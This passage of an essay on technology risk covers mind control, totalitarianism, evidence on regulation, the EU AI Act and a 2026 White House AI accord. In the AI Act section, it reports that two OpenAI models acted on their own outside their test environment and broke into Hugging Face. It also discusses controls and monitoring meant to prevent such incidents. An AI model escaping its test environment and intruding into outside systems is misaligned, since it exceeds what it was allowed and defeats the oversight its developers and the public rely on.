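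In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the CIA partly funded, tried to erase patients' habits of thought and replace them. He gave them intensive electric shocks, kept them asleep with drugs for weeks and played them recorded messages over and over. Many lost memories permanently, but he never managed to install new personalities. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, eventually concluded that the work had been largely useless. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, but the surviving records suggest that damaging a mind is far easier than controlling it.

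Scientists have since made much more progress in reading brains than in controlling them. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. Each person first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and could defeat the decoder by silently counting or naming animals. Brain implants are more precise. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues used them to decode sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The system also picked up some numbers that people were counting in their heads without trying to communicate them. The researchers showed that it could stay locked until the user thought of a password, but this protects users only if whoever controls the device allows it.

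Electrical stimulation deep in the brain relieves the tremor of Parkinson's disease and occasionally makes patients impulsive or changes their mood. But even a general change of mood is hard to produce deliberately. In a 2017 trial of 90 severely depressed volunteers, 20 per cent of those who received stimulation responded within six months, compared with 17 per cent of those whose implants were switched off. A political opinion is a much more specific target than a mood, and nobody knows which cells to stimulate to produce one.

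Governments have started to prepare anyway. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent. It also advises against non-medical use on children and warns that employers might use the devices to monitor staff. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so people will have these protections only where national laws provide them.

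### An objection from Deutsch's own rule

People threatened by weapons or surveillance can still look for a defence. A technology that reliably made people unable to criticise ideas would be a deeper problem for Deutsch's argument that evils come from lack of knowledge, because people need criticism to find the knowledge they lack.

Deutsch himself gave the premise for this objection. He told Harris that since all knowledge is conjectural and open to improvement, protecting the means of improving it matters more than any particular piece of it. He concluded that institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are immoral, because they could be right only if somebody already had the final truth. He thinks this also explains why slavery is an abomination.

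Suppose someone discovers how to make people unable to question their rulers. The discovery is knowledge, and a remarkable technical advance. But once rulers have used it on everyone, nobody can discover that using it was a mistake. By Deutsch's rule, no benefit from the discovery could justify that loss. His usual remedy for a dangerous invention, creating more knowledge quickly, would no longer be available.

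The objection refutes the claim that every technological advance is good, but not Deutsch's principle, because he can attribute this evil, like any other, to ignorance. His rule also counts more clearly against using the technology than against studying it. The research might be dual use, since better decoders would help both scientists who want to restore speech to paralysed people and police who want to read thoughts.

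### Whether such a technology is possible

The best reply is that no such technology exists and that creative minds would resist it. MKUltra failed despite the CIA's money and secrecy. Chatbots that secretly tried to persuade people barely changed their views, and people who believed false claims gave them up when corrected. Rulers would also need some creative people to maintain the system and deal with unexpected problems, and those people might turn against it.

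This is a strong reply for the present, but Deutsch can't easily extend it to the future. He holds that anything physics permits is achievable with the right knowledge, and that nobody can predict what people will discover. He even speculated to Harris that microscopic surgery could give a chimpanzee the ideas it needs to become creative. If surgery could make a brain creative, it is hard to see which law of physics would prevent surgery from removing that creativity.

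Deutsch's view of history also conflicts with the claim that creative minds resist control. Harris asked him to imagine a world of billions of people who could not understand the theory of computation. Deutsch answered that this nightmare had happened, and had lasted for almost all of human existence. People had the same creative capacity as we do, but their cultures prevented them from using it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he explains that these static societies survived through ideas that disabled their members' critical faculties. Parents passed on customs and taboos along with a fear of questioning them, and the children grew up to do the same. If he is right, disabling criticism in most people never required advanced technology.

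Many anthropologists would dispute this account. Joseph Henrich, for example, argues that small, isolated groups lose skills and invent little because they have few people to learn from, whatever their attitude to criticism. If population size explains most of the slow change, Deutsch has less reason to think that culture can suppress creativity so thoroughly, and he loses much of his explanation for why progress took so long to begin.

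A controller could stop a criticism from spreading while leaving every individual able to think. Suppose that each person who adopts a new criticism convinces 1.5 others on average, so that it spreads through the society. If censorship, distraction and persuasion cut that number by 40 per cent, to 0.9, each new critic will convince an average of only nine people, directly and indirectly, before the criticism dies out.

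Experience with censorship suggests that this danger is real but reversible. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some students to read it, those students continued afterwards, and their political views changed substantially. The students were still able to criticize, but most had not known what information they lacked.

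### Caplan on permanent totalitarianism

If rulers could prevent criticism for long enough, they might never lose power. Bryan Caplan, whose estimates of the risk of lasting world totalitarianism appear in the discussion of surveillance, explains how this could happen in his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*. He argues that regimes like Stalin's and Mao's used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power because they wanted to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. People don't want to change, so this took terror on a massive scale. A technology that changed people directly would make much of the terror unnecessary.

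Caplan argues that Hitler's regime ended because foreign armies destroyed it, while Stalin's and Mao's became milder after their deaths because their successors no longer shared their zeal. In *What the Future Holds*, a short summary of the argument, he says that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, future leaders must learn about those countries to avoid falling behind, and what they learn demoralizes them.

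New technology could help rulers escape this dilemma. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that better lie detection could help them remove anyone who is not a true believer, behavioural engineering could produce more believers, and longer lives for leaders would postpone the problem of succession. A world government would remove the demoralizing comparison with freer countries. 80,000 Hours considers Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent much too high for truly perpetual totalitarianism. But it quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a regime need not last forever to be an existential catastrophe (an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects), as long as it destroys almost all our chances of a good future.

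Caplan himself gives a reason for doubt in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, in observing that stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who after two generations greatly outnumber the true believers. North Korea shows that this process isn't reliable. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and is now in its third generation. Since 2020, people there have faced the death penalty for distributing South Korean films. The regime has survived without any advanced control of minds, though with a powerful neighbour's support.

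Caplan's permanent dictatorship and Deutsch's static societies would both stop the growth of knowledge. A dictatorship depends on rulers who deliberately suppress ideas, so it is vulnerable whenever power changes hands. In a static society, nearly everyone enforces the customs, even on the rulers, so the death of any one person may change nothing. A dictatorship that could reliably shape minds might become more like a static society with each generation and eventually no longer need a dictator.

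It might not even be unpleasant. Deutsch told Harris that he could imagine a society a million times richer than ours that had settled into a ritual in which everyone always did the same things and nobody really suffered. This seemed like hell to him. He compared its people to someone on the highest mountain in Britain who doesn't know that Everest exists. Those who care only about how people feel may find this too harsh, but even they have reason to worry, because a society that can't notice its own mistakes would be helpless against any danger its founders had not foreseen.

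The world escaped from static societies partly because there were so many of them. Deutsch thinks that several societies began to develop a tradition of criticism and that all but one failed. Suppose each society has a 1 per cent chance per century of succeeding. With 100 independent societies, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given century is about 63 per cent. Under a single world government it would be 1 per cent, and a technology that disabled criticism would reduce it further.

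## The claim that regulation usually works poorly

Someone can take a middle position, accepting that some weapons and some kinds of surveillance are terrible but still wanting governments to leave technology mostly alone, because they think regulation does little good or makes things worse. As the example of the five inventions showed, an authority that blocks harmful inventions can still leave society worse off if it also blocks a very useful one. So we need to know how often real regulators make such mistakes and how much harm they do.

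People who think regulation usually works poorly argue that regulators know too little, that they end up serving the industries they oversee, and that the public blames them more for allowing harmful products than for blocking useful ones. These arguments are independent and call for different remedies. Better information would help a regulator that knows too little, for example, but not one that serves the industry.

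### Ignorance, capture and blame

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the problem of knowledge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets around trams and bicycles, but nobody knew that cars would kill over a million people a year. Now that the deaths are known, most cities would have to be rebuilt to do without cars.

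Suppose that one new technology in ten will turn out badly and nobody can tell which. An early ban on all ten would block the nine good ones, but waiting until the harm is clear would let the bad one become entrenched. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that would stay easy to correct, which is advice about what kind of rules to make. He did not conclude that governments should do nothing.

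The economist Friedrich Hayek made a broader version of the argument. He held that central planners lack the knowledge they need to use resources well. *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), a chapter of a White House economic report, uses his point to argue against regulation. But prices carry no information about how a transaction affects people outside it, such as those who live downwind of a power station. The chapter accepts that markets fail in such cases, and says their failures should be compared with the government's.

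Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator bends its decisions to serve the industry it regulates. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule takes $1 from each of 100 million customers and gives $10 million to each of ten companies. The companies will lobby hard for the rule, but hardly any customer will write a letter to save $1. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938. The White House chapter gives the current example of 35 states that require government permission to open or expand certain health facilities. One study found that such laws raise health spending by 3.1 per cent.

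Stigler's theory works best for rules that keep competitors out, and less well for rules that industries fight for decades, such as limits on pollution. Capture can also make rules too weak. An industry strong enough to control its regulator could probably also block regulation, so someone who fears capture may reasonably want a more independent regulator instead of none.

The argument about blame is that even officials who mean well have reason to be too cautious. If an official approves a drug that kills 1,000 people, there will be hearings and lawsuits, but if the official delays one that would have saved 10,000, almost nobody complains, because the families don't know it would have helped. Henry Miller, who reviewed human insulin for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1982, wrote that his team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than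 30. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but worried about how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Ridley similarly complains that the European Union's precautionary principle holds new products to a higher standard than the more dangerous ones they might replace.

Governments can change these incentives. In the late 1980s AIDS patients, who knew how delays in approving drugs harmed them, protested outside the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the resulting side effects took away at most 56,000. These figures support the argument that officials had been too slow, but they also show that a reform can correct the bias without abolishing the regulator.

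### Drugs, airlines, reactors and apps

The most famous study of delay is Sam Peltzman's, from 1973. The drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In response, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He calculated from the size of the market that it would have stayed at about 40 without the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending.

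Part of this fall probably had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law had a substantial effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Peltzman also inferred the value of drugs from what doctors prescribed, which is a poor guide if doctors can't tell which drugs work. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that it had approved before 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it judged 1,051 ineffective.

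Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed research on a much wider range of American policies in *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006). He concluded that the government's failures may have cost considerably more than the market failures it was trying to correct. His clearest evidence comes from deregulation. In 1993 he estimated that removing controls on prices and entry in airlines, road haulage and other industries was benefiting Americans by at least $36 billion a year. This is strong evidence against rules that restrict competition, but those rules were not meant to protect people from dangerous technology. Winston also compared policies with the most efficient alternative, so a rule could do more good than harm and still count as a failure.

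Nuclear power is a better test, because the rules did concern safety. Charles Komanoff calculated that the inflation-adjusted cost of building American reactors rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68 per cent for coal plants. He attributed most of the difference to stricter safety requirements. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed a smaller share of rising costs to regulation. They found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But indirect expenses are hard to separate from the effects of regulation, since changing the rules halfway through construction also creates work for engineers and supervisors. South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and its reactors became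 cheaper. That suggests the cost comes less from safety itself than from how a country pursues it, although in 2012 South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more coal or gas. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a working paper that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Regulators and politicians rarely take the blame for deaths like these because nobody can identify the victims.

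The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. They estimated that in the long run the law reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

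Google sells apps worldwide, so the researchers had no similar market without the law for comparison. Google also tightened its own requirements for apps in the same period. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The loss of new apps that were never released is more serious, because nobody can predict which of them would have become popular. But the estimate counts only the value of using apps, so it leaves out any benefit from protecting people's data.

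Estimates for whole economies have the same defect in a more extreme form. The White House chapter cites a calculation by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto that the growth of federal rules slowed American economic growth by 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012, and that the economy would otherwise have been nearly 25 per cent larger. Gross domestic product doesn't include the value of a longer life or cleaner air, so this method would count even an excellent safety rule as a loss if it lowered output. In another calculation, the chapter assumes that rules bring no market benefits at all, an assumption it describes in a footnote as "surely violated in practice".

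Compliance costs have grown. The White House counts about 400,000 binding restrictions in federal regulations in 1970 and 1.1 million in 2024. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also cites evidence of rising costs, but interprets it using a theory that people buy more safety as they get richer, because a second car is worth less to them than the first while an extra year of life keeps its value. On that theory, people wanted some of the growth in rules.

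### Petrol, ozone, dirty air and plane crashes

Leaded petrol is the best-known case in which regulation clearly worked. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and for the next four decades the industry funded most of the research on the subject. The United States did not begin to reduce the lead in petrol until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

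Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent. Scott Grosse and colleagues estimated that this raised young children's average IQ by 2.2 to 4.7 points, and that the resulting increase in lifetime earnings was worth $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's births. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had expected its largest cut to lead in petrol, in 1985, to cost roughly half a billion dollars a year. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and most paint, which explains part of the fall. But even if cutting lead in petrol caused only a tenth of it, the benefits would be at least 20 times the cost.

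The history of leaded petrol also supports the first two arguments against regulators, who failed to act when the technology was young, partly because the industry controlled the evidence, and then took half a century to correct the mistake. But this history doesn't show that regulation does little good, because the damage came from the long period without it. Once governments acted, they removed a deeply entrenched technology.

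In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of these substances. The EPA estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2101. The estimate assumes that without the treaty, countries would have kept using more of the chemicals indefinitely. This is pessimistic, since some countries had begun to restrict aerosol sprays before the treaty. The treaty also had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, so Stigler might have argued that the treaty succeeded partly because it suited a powerful company.

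Air pollution affects far more people. In 2011 the EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would bring benefits of about $2 trillion in 2020, at a cost of $65 billion, mainly by preventing 230,000 early deaths. The EPA has an interest in judging its own work favourably, so independent studies are valuable. Adam Isen, Maya Rossin-Slater and Reed Walker used the fact that the 1970 act forced some counties, but not others, to clean their air. Children born in the newly regulated counties just after the change earned about 1 per cent more at age 30 than those born just before. Walker also found that, after the 1990 amendments, workers in newly regulated industries lost earnings worth about 20 per cent of a year's pay on average, mostly because some lost their jobs.

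Flying has improved the most. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk to airline passengers worldwide fell from about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Some of the improvement came from more reliable jet engines and airlines' own reasons to avoid crashes, but safety rules also spread the lessons of each crash to every airline. Congress removed the controls on fares and routes in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and flying continued to get cheaper and safer. Airlines are therefore a success for both economic deregulation and safety regulation.

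Even aviation regulation has had a serious case of something like capture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because of software the FAA had not properly understood.

### What "usually" means

These cases seem to contradict one another partly because "usually" has more than one meaning. Suppose a government makes 100 rules that each cost 1. If 90 of them achieve nothing and the other ten bring benefits of 20 each, most of the rules fail, but together they return 200 for the 100 spent. Conversely, if 95 rules each gain 1 and the other five each lose 30, nearly every rule works, but the country is worse off by 55. Optimists defend invention by its total effect, not by the share of inventions that turn out well, and they should judge rules the same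 way.

US government figures help to settle which of the two cases is closer to the truth. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the estimates of benefits and costs that agencies make when they issue rules. Its *Draft Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2017) covers the ten years to September 2016, in which agencies published 36,255 final rules. OMB reviewed some of these rules and classed 609 as major, and it had usable estimates of both benefits and costs for 137 of the 609. The figures below are in billions of 2001 dollars a year.

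| Rules, 2006–2016 | Number | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major rules with both estimates | 137 | 219–695 | 59–88 |
| EPA's air rules | 26 | 139–521 | 38–46 |
| Energy efficiency rules | 26 | 17.5–29.9 | 6.0–9.0 |
| FAA's rules | 6 | 0.4–2.9 | 0.5–1.1 |
| EPA's water rules | 4 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.8–1.1 |

The lowest estimate of the benefits of the 26 air rules is well above the highest estimate of what all 137 rules cost. Even if the other 111 rules (81 per cent) had produced no benefits, the whole set would still have been worth having. Much of the benefit comes from two air rules. A 2007 rule on fine particles was worth $19 billion to $167 billion a year, and a 2011 rule limiting emissions from power stations was worth $28 billion to $77 billion.

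Some of the other rules look poor even by the agencies' own figures. The four water rules probably had costs about equal to their benefits, or slightly higher. Even the FAA, a regulator with an excellent record, issued six rules whose benefits may or may not have exceeded their costs, perhaps because flying was already so safe that little risk was left to remove.

Critics have several good objections to these totals. The totals are forecasts, made before the rules took effect by the agencies that wanted to issue them. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson checked 28 such forecasts against what happened and found that agencies overestimated costs much more often than they underestimated them, though this was partly because the rules reduced pollution less than expected. The totals also omit most rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual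 Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025) gives this omission and doubts about the air pollution estimates as reasons for a cynical interpretation of the figures.

Those doubts matter most because the air rules determine the result. Nearly all their benefits come from preventing early deaths by reducing fine particles. This is true even of the 2011 rule, which was designed to control mercury and other toxic pollutants. The calculation assumes that particles cause deaths at the low concentrations most Americans breathe. It also puts a price on risk. OMB explains that if each of 50,000 people would pay $150 to avoid a 1 in 50,000 chance of death, preventing one death among them is worth $7.5 million. If either the number of deaths prevented or the price were half what the agencies assumed, the lowest estimate of the air rules' benefits would fall to about $69 billion a year. That would no longer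 cover the highest estimate of what all the rules cost, though it would still be 50 per cent more than the highest estimate of what the air rules cost.

The agencies may also have underestimated costs. The White House chapter relies on the economist Casey Mulligan, who studied rules from the Biden administration. Mulligan concluded that four regulators had missed $16 in costs for every $1 they reported, and that the other agencies, which include the EPA, had reported about 59 per cent of the costs of their rules. If the 59 per cent figure also applies to the earlier air rules, they cost up to $78 billion a year instead of $46 billion, which is still much less than $139 billion.

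Air rules don't always account for most of the benefits. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) estimated that 19 major rules from the 2023 fiscal year would bring annual benefits of $49 billion to $78 billion and cost $15 billion to $19 billion a year, in 2022 dollars. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, which used a draft with almost the same totals, five EPA rules accounted for $21 billion to $37 billion of the benefits and about $13 billion of the costs. The other 14 rules therefore had higher estimated benefits per dollar of cost than the EPA's.

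The claim that regulation usually works poorly may be true if it means that most rules achieve little, which nobody has measured. It is probably false of the total effect of major American rules. The current administration's accounts can't settle the matter because they cover the costs of regulation but not its benefits. *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports that eliminating regulations in 2025 will save about $211.8 billion in regulatory costs. Eliminating them would be good if they resembled the limits on new hospitals, but terrible if they resembled the limits on lead.

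### When the first failure is the last

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harm that people could observe and then reduce. Investigators made flying safer by studying wreckage, and governments removed lead after doctors measured it in millions of children. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to an exception, since governments signed it before anyone could count the victims, but they already had two years of measurements showing a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

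Opponents of regulation usually propose letting people experiment and dealing with the damage through courts, insurance and later rules. That doesn't work for a technology whose first serious failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to use those remedies. Most of the evidence for regulation doesn't apply to such a technology either, because its supporters' best examples show regulators learning from disasters.

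How often rules fail is then a poor guide to whether they are worth having. Suppose a rule costs $50 billion a year and has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing, but a 10 per cent chance of reducing the yearly risk of human extinction by 1 in 1,000. On average it reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million for each life, the lives of 340 million Americans alone are worth $3,400 trillion, so the rule is worth $340 billion a year, almost seven times its cost. The $10 million figure is a price for small individual risks and may not apply to the end of a whole society, so the exact result means little, but the rule would be worth having even if that price were five times too high.

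The same calculation can also show that a rule is not worth its cost. If the rule also has a 10 per cent chance of *raising* the risk by 1 in 1,000, for example by delaying a defence or moving the work to a less careful country, its expected benefit is zero and the $50 billion is wasted. Deutsch's case against precaution is, in effect, that this happens often. For irreversible dangers, then, the argument from ignorance is the most important of the three, and whether a particular rule lowers or raises the risk matters much more than whether rules in general tend to succeed.

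Regulators can be fairly confident that some rules will help rather than harm. Requiring companies to report accidents, let inspectors in and keep records seldom makes a catastrophe more likely, and it gives officials the knowledge that Collingridge said they lack early in a technology's development. These requirements can still do harm if the reports reveal dangerous methods to the wrong people, or if officials mistake paperwork for safety. Bans are harder to get right, and require a better understanding of the danger.

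### The EU AI Act and the White House accord

AI is the current test of all these arguments because it is changing faster than legislators can write laws. Europe has chosen a binding law, while the United States has so far chosen a voluntary agreement.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as the law firm Cooley explains. In July 2026 the EU postponed one of the most important stages, the obligations for "high-risk" systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The official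 reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the standards and other support companies need should be in place first.

An opponent of regulation could cite this as an example of officials making rules before they knew what the rules required. A supporter could answer that officials noticed the problem and changed the law before it did much damage. Both have a point, though the delay also leaves people without protection the EU had promised them. Legislators can still move quickly when a harm is obvious. The amending law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

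The rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes as less simple than their name suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

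It is much less clear whether the Commission knows enough to use its powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted on their own outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). National governments were also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact.

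The American agreement has the opposite weakness. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The people who carry out the accord will understand the technology better than any government department does, but they also work for the companies or depend on them for fees.

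The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

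The controls should, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible aim after the Hugging Face incident. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor, a system that failed badly in finance when Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000.

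Stigler's theory doesn't fit the accord exactly, because the companies have not used the accord to keep competitors out. They have instead obtained official approval, which industries also want from governments, while giving up little. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the public gets anything in return. A separate American framework, under which the government reviews the most advanced models, is voluntary and confidential, and in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

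The two approaches could correct each other's faults. Europe can keep a model off the market, but that power would come too late if the model did its damage while its developer was still testing it, as the two OpenAI models did. Preventing such damage requires people inside the company to watch the tests. The accord's internal teams and auditors could fill that role if they had to report what they found to someone with the authority to stop the work.

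## Whether harmful technologies can be identified and held back

An authority with the power to stop dangerous work still has to recognize it and stop it everywhere that matters. Bostrom has argued since 2002 that the order in which inventions arrive matters more than the overall pace of technological progress. He recommends differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first.

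### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom conjectures that if research never stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible. Nobody could then keep a weapon out of the world forever, but people could still influence when it arrived. The society in the earlier example discovers a weapon in year 60 and the defence against it in year 100. If it moved enough researchers from weapons to defence to get both in year 80, it would never face the weapon without a defence, and it would still make a discovery every year. Scientists would have to give up much less than if they followed Joy's call to abandon whole fields.

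Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this idea in November 2023, partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants inventors to focus on technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He argues that people can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy, as the Swiss did behind their mountains.

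Buterin mainly wants to speed up defensive technologies, because he distrusts anyone who would have the power to slow other technologies down. But in January 2025 he suggested building the means to slow AI in an emergency, by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Both proposals depend on people being able to tell which technologies are protective. This is easy for air filters, which are hard to use in an attack, but harder for missile defences, which can make a first strike safer for the country that launches it.

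### Safety that markets do not supply

Protective technology also needs someone to pay for it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that markets supply some kinds of safety well and others badly. After several Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in the air in the early 1950s, customers stopped buying them and rival manufacturers learned from the crashes. Markets respond this way when a danger is immediate, visible and borne by the customer, but they respond poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on strangers, as with carbon dioxide.

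By this standard, AI companies have good reason to make their models polite and obedient, because customers want that, but much less reason to protect the world from what people might do with the knowledge those models produce. Nielsen worries that making models well-behaved adds to this danger, because well-behaved models sell better and the revenue funds more powerful ones.

One remedy Nielsen considers is a tax on danger, equal to the expected damage to other people, but he admits that nobody knows how to calculate that damage. He notes that even for carbon dioxide, which is easy to measure, the US government's estimate of the damage from one tonne was about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. A tax on AI would also fall on the many people who use it harmlessly.

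In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) doubts that developers can solve the problem by making the tools safe. His example is Evo 2, an AI model of biology that the Arc Institute trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model is very bad at designing them. But the institute released the model openly, so anyone can train it further on the missing viruses. Gene therapy researchers have a good reason to do so, because they use modified viruses to deliver treatments.

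Nielsen would rather protect the surroundings, as societies do against fire. Matches are still dangerous, but as of 2014 Americans spent more than $300 billion a year, nearly 2 per cent of national income, on fire safety, including fireproof materials, alarms and inspections. He would like something comparable for biology, but says nobody yet has a convincing programme for the dangers of advanced AI.

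### Lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, had already rejected the idea of holding back selected technologies. In 1955 von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, called it a "pseudosolution". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parts of science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, only stopping all progress would stop the harmful part.
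2. Useful and harmful techniques are neighbours in every field, so nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".
3. Governments that try to keep military science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade".
4. Because harmful techniques have military uses, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage, so the ban would have to be worldwide.
5. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts.

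He added that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after a disaster. The best alternative he could offer was patience, flexibility and intelligence.

The atom bomb fits his estimate of how long secrecy lasts. The United States first tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own in August 1949. Nielsen's account of Evo 2 supports the second step. He argues that any deep enough understanding of nature is dual use. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both computer chips and nuclear weapons.

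But von Neumann was arguing against permanent separation, and differential technological development needs only a delay. He conceded that gaining a few years can matter in military secrecy. A five-year delay is enough if a defence takes four years to build and somebody is building it, but it achieves little if the defence takes 20.

Nielsen also gives a reason to think some delays could last. Techniques can be combined in so many ways that people will never invent most possible technologies. If he is right, a dangerous technology that needs many deliberate steps may never exist unless someone sets out to build it.

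### Five attempts at restraint

Scientists and governments have tried to hold back particular technologies several times, with very different results.

| Technology | Who held back | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) | Molecular biologists, at the request of 11 American scientists | About seven months from July 1974, then strict laboratory rules for several years | Delays to some experiments |
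| Nuclear weapons | All but nine states | Since 1970 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, sanctions and military strikes |
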